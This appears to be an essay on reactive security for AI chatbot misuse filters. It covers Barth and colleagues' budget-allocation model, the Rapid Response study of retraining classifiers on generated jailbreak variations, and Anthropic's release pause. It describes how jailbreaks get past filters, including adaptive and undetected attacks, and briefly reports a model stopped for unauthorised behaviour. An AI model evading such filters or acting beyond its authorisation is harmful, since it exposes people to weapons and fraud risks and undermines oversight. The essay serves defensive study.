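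Within two months, Anthropic had tightened one filter and loosened another in response to users' behavior, although it had put a great deal of work into anticipating attacks before the release.

### Learning from every past attack

The idea that a defender should react to attacks has a theory behind it. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) asked when a defender who only reacts can do as well as one who plans.

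In the model, a company has a fixed security budget B. An attack is a series of steps, such as breaking into a web server and from there into a customer database, and the attacker collects a reward for each place reached. The company divides its budget among the steps. Spending d on a step makes that step cost the attacker d/w, where w measures how hard the step is to defend. The attacker's profit is the rewards minus the costs.

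The game has many rounds. In each, the company sets its budget, the attacker chooses an attack knowing that budget, and the company sees which steps the attacker used. It never learns the rewards, and it doesn't know a step exists until someone uses it. It then divides the budget according to a weight for each step:

weight = (1/β)^(number of past attacks on the step / w)

β is a number below 1 that sets how strongly the company reacts. Each step gets a share of the budget equal to its share of the total weight.

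An example with two doors that are equally hard to defend shows why this works. If a company puts its whole budget B on the last door attacked, a burglar can alternate between the doors and always find one undefended. The best fixed plan puts half the budget on each door, so every attack costs the burglar 0.5B. If the company instead uses the weights with β = 0.9, and each door has been attacked once, the doors have equal budgets and the next attack costs 0.5B. The attacked door's weight is then 1.11 times the other's, which leaves 47% of the budget on the other door. Switching to that door costs the burglar 0.47B and makes the weights equal again. The burglar therefore pays about 0.49B per attack on average, nearly as much as under the best fixed plan, even though the company never tries to predict an attack.

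Barth and colleagues proved that something similar holds for any system and any sequence of attacks. With n steps, T attacks and m as the average of 1/w, the attacker's average profit exceeds the average profit against the best fixed plan by at most:

B · √(ln n / 2T) + B · (ln n + m) / T

With ten steps and every w equal to 1, the limit is 14% of the budget after 100 attacks and about 1% after 10,000. β moves closer to 1 as attacks accumulate, so the company reacts less to each new one. The researchers proved a similar result for attackers who care about their return on each dollar spent.

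In this comparison, the defender with the fixed plan knows the whole system and all the rewards. Real planners know less, and a reactive defender can then do much better than they do. Suppose a building has ten storerooms and only one holds anything valuable. A planner who doesn't know which one must spread the budget evenly, so the thief faces only a tenth of it each time. The reactive defender soon moves nearly all of the budget to the valuable room. It also spends nothing on attacks that never happen, whereas Raff and colleagues criticized robust models for defending against such attacks.

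The result holds only if the defender notices attacks and can move the budget without penalty, and if no single attack is catastrophic. The model also leaves out patches that stop an attack outright, because it assumes that spending only makes attacks more expensive.

### Patching a filter from one example

A company that runs its own chatbot meets the first two conditions fairly well, since it can watch for misuse and retrain a filter whenever it likes. Anderson Morris, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*, mentions a September 2026 threat report in which Anthropic described people using Claude for purposes from weapons development to surveillance and fraud.

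Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how much a filter can learn from very few attacks. They took six jailbreak strategies and showed the defender one successful example of each. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variations on each example, applying the same trick to other harmful requests. The researchers used these variations and ordinary harmless questions to retrain a classifier that screened requests to three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. They set its threshold to keep the refusal rate the same.

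Retraining cut the success rate of new attacks using the same six strategies by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of altered versions of those strategies, which stood in for attackers who adapt, by a factor of more than 15. Most of the improvement came from the generated variations. Averaged over both kinds of attack, jailbreaks succeeded 12% of the time when the classifier was trained on only the original examples and 1.3% when it was trained on the full set. Another method, in which a language model wrote text patterns for software to match, worked well on the original strategies but much less well on the altered ones, a weakness it shares with antivirus signatures.

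The altered versions were fixed in advance, though, so nobody tuned an attack against the retrained filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the method might find ways to exploit it. The experiment also assumed that the company can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, using a check too slow to run during the conversation. If a careful attacker succeeds unnoticed, the filter cannot be retrained on that attack, just as the phishing filter could not learn from pages that never reached the analysts.

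### When one success could be catastrophic

Barth and colleagues say that reacting is a poor defence against catastrophic attacks, because the defender has no later round in which to use the lesson. Their formula is consistent with this. For a single attack on the ten-step system, it gives a limit of more than four times the budget, although the gap between any two defences can't exceed the budget. The limit is uninformative until the sixth attack. The reactive defender also starts with no budget allocated to any step, so the first attack meets no defence.

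The theorem compares both defenders on the same list of attacks, so the attacker's rewards cancel out and only the costs remain. It guarantees that attacks will cost nearly as much as under the best plan, but it doesn't limit the damage, and the cost may not deter someone who wants to kill many people.

Defenders may still get several chances to stop someone seeking help with a weapon, because a non-expert needs many answers. Sharma and colleagues model this using their most successful participant, who got detailed answers to 60% of questions. If each step of a weapons project succeeded independently at that rate, and partial answers were useless, an attacker would complete ten steps 0.6% of the time. Peng and colleagues likewise expect rapid response to work best when an attacker needs to use a jailbroken model for a long time.

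The case for reacting to jailbreaks after they appear assumes that each step of an attack succeeds or fails independently, but a universal jailbreak can make all the steps succeed together. Somebody who has one can ask every question in an afternoon, and the company can't take the answers back. Hacking leaves even less time, since a single working exploit may do its harm within minutes. Reacting therefore makes sense where the harm from a failure is small or slow. For weapons, it works only if the company notices the jailbreak before the attacker has finished asking questions.

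Reacting to a filter's false positives is much safer than reacting to the attacks it misses, because no single refused question about protein is a catastrophe. A company can therefore anticipate attacks by starting with a filter that is too strict, then use complaints from harmless users to loosen it, as Anthropic did with biology. But the company can loosen the filter too much, and complaints won't reveal that, because people who benefit from a gap don't report it.

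A company can also decline to release a model. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, because it had found them "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the passage. The pause came after the bounties, the redesign of the classifiers and five months of experience with Fable 5.

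The decision to hold the model back makes sense under the theory of reactive security. A company can learn from attacks on a released model only if it can withstand the damage they do, and each attack does more damage when the model is more capable. Holding the model back lets the company learn from paid testers instead, whose successful attacks cost it a bounty. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators such as METR and SecureBio access like that of its own staff. But the passage gives no figure for the standard, so outsiders can't tell how close the classifiers are to meeting it.

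Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks to the training of the next model. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including several senior leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. OpenAI had stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of the model's own unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

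Securing the weights also helps prevent misuse, because the classifiers run alongside the model on the company's computers, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without them. A company can patch a filter overnight or withdraw a model from its customers, as happened with Fable 5, but neither measure affects a stolen copy.
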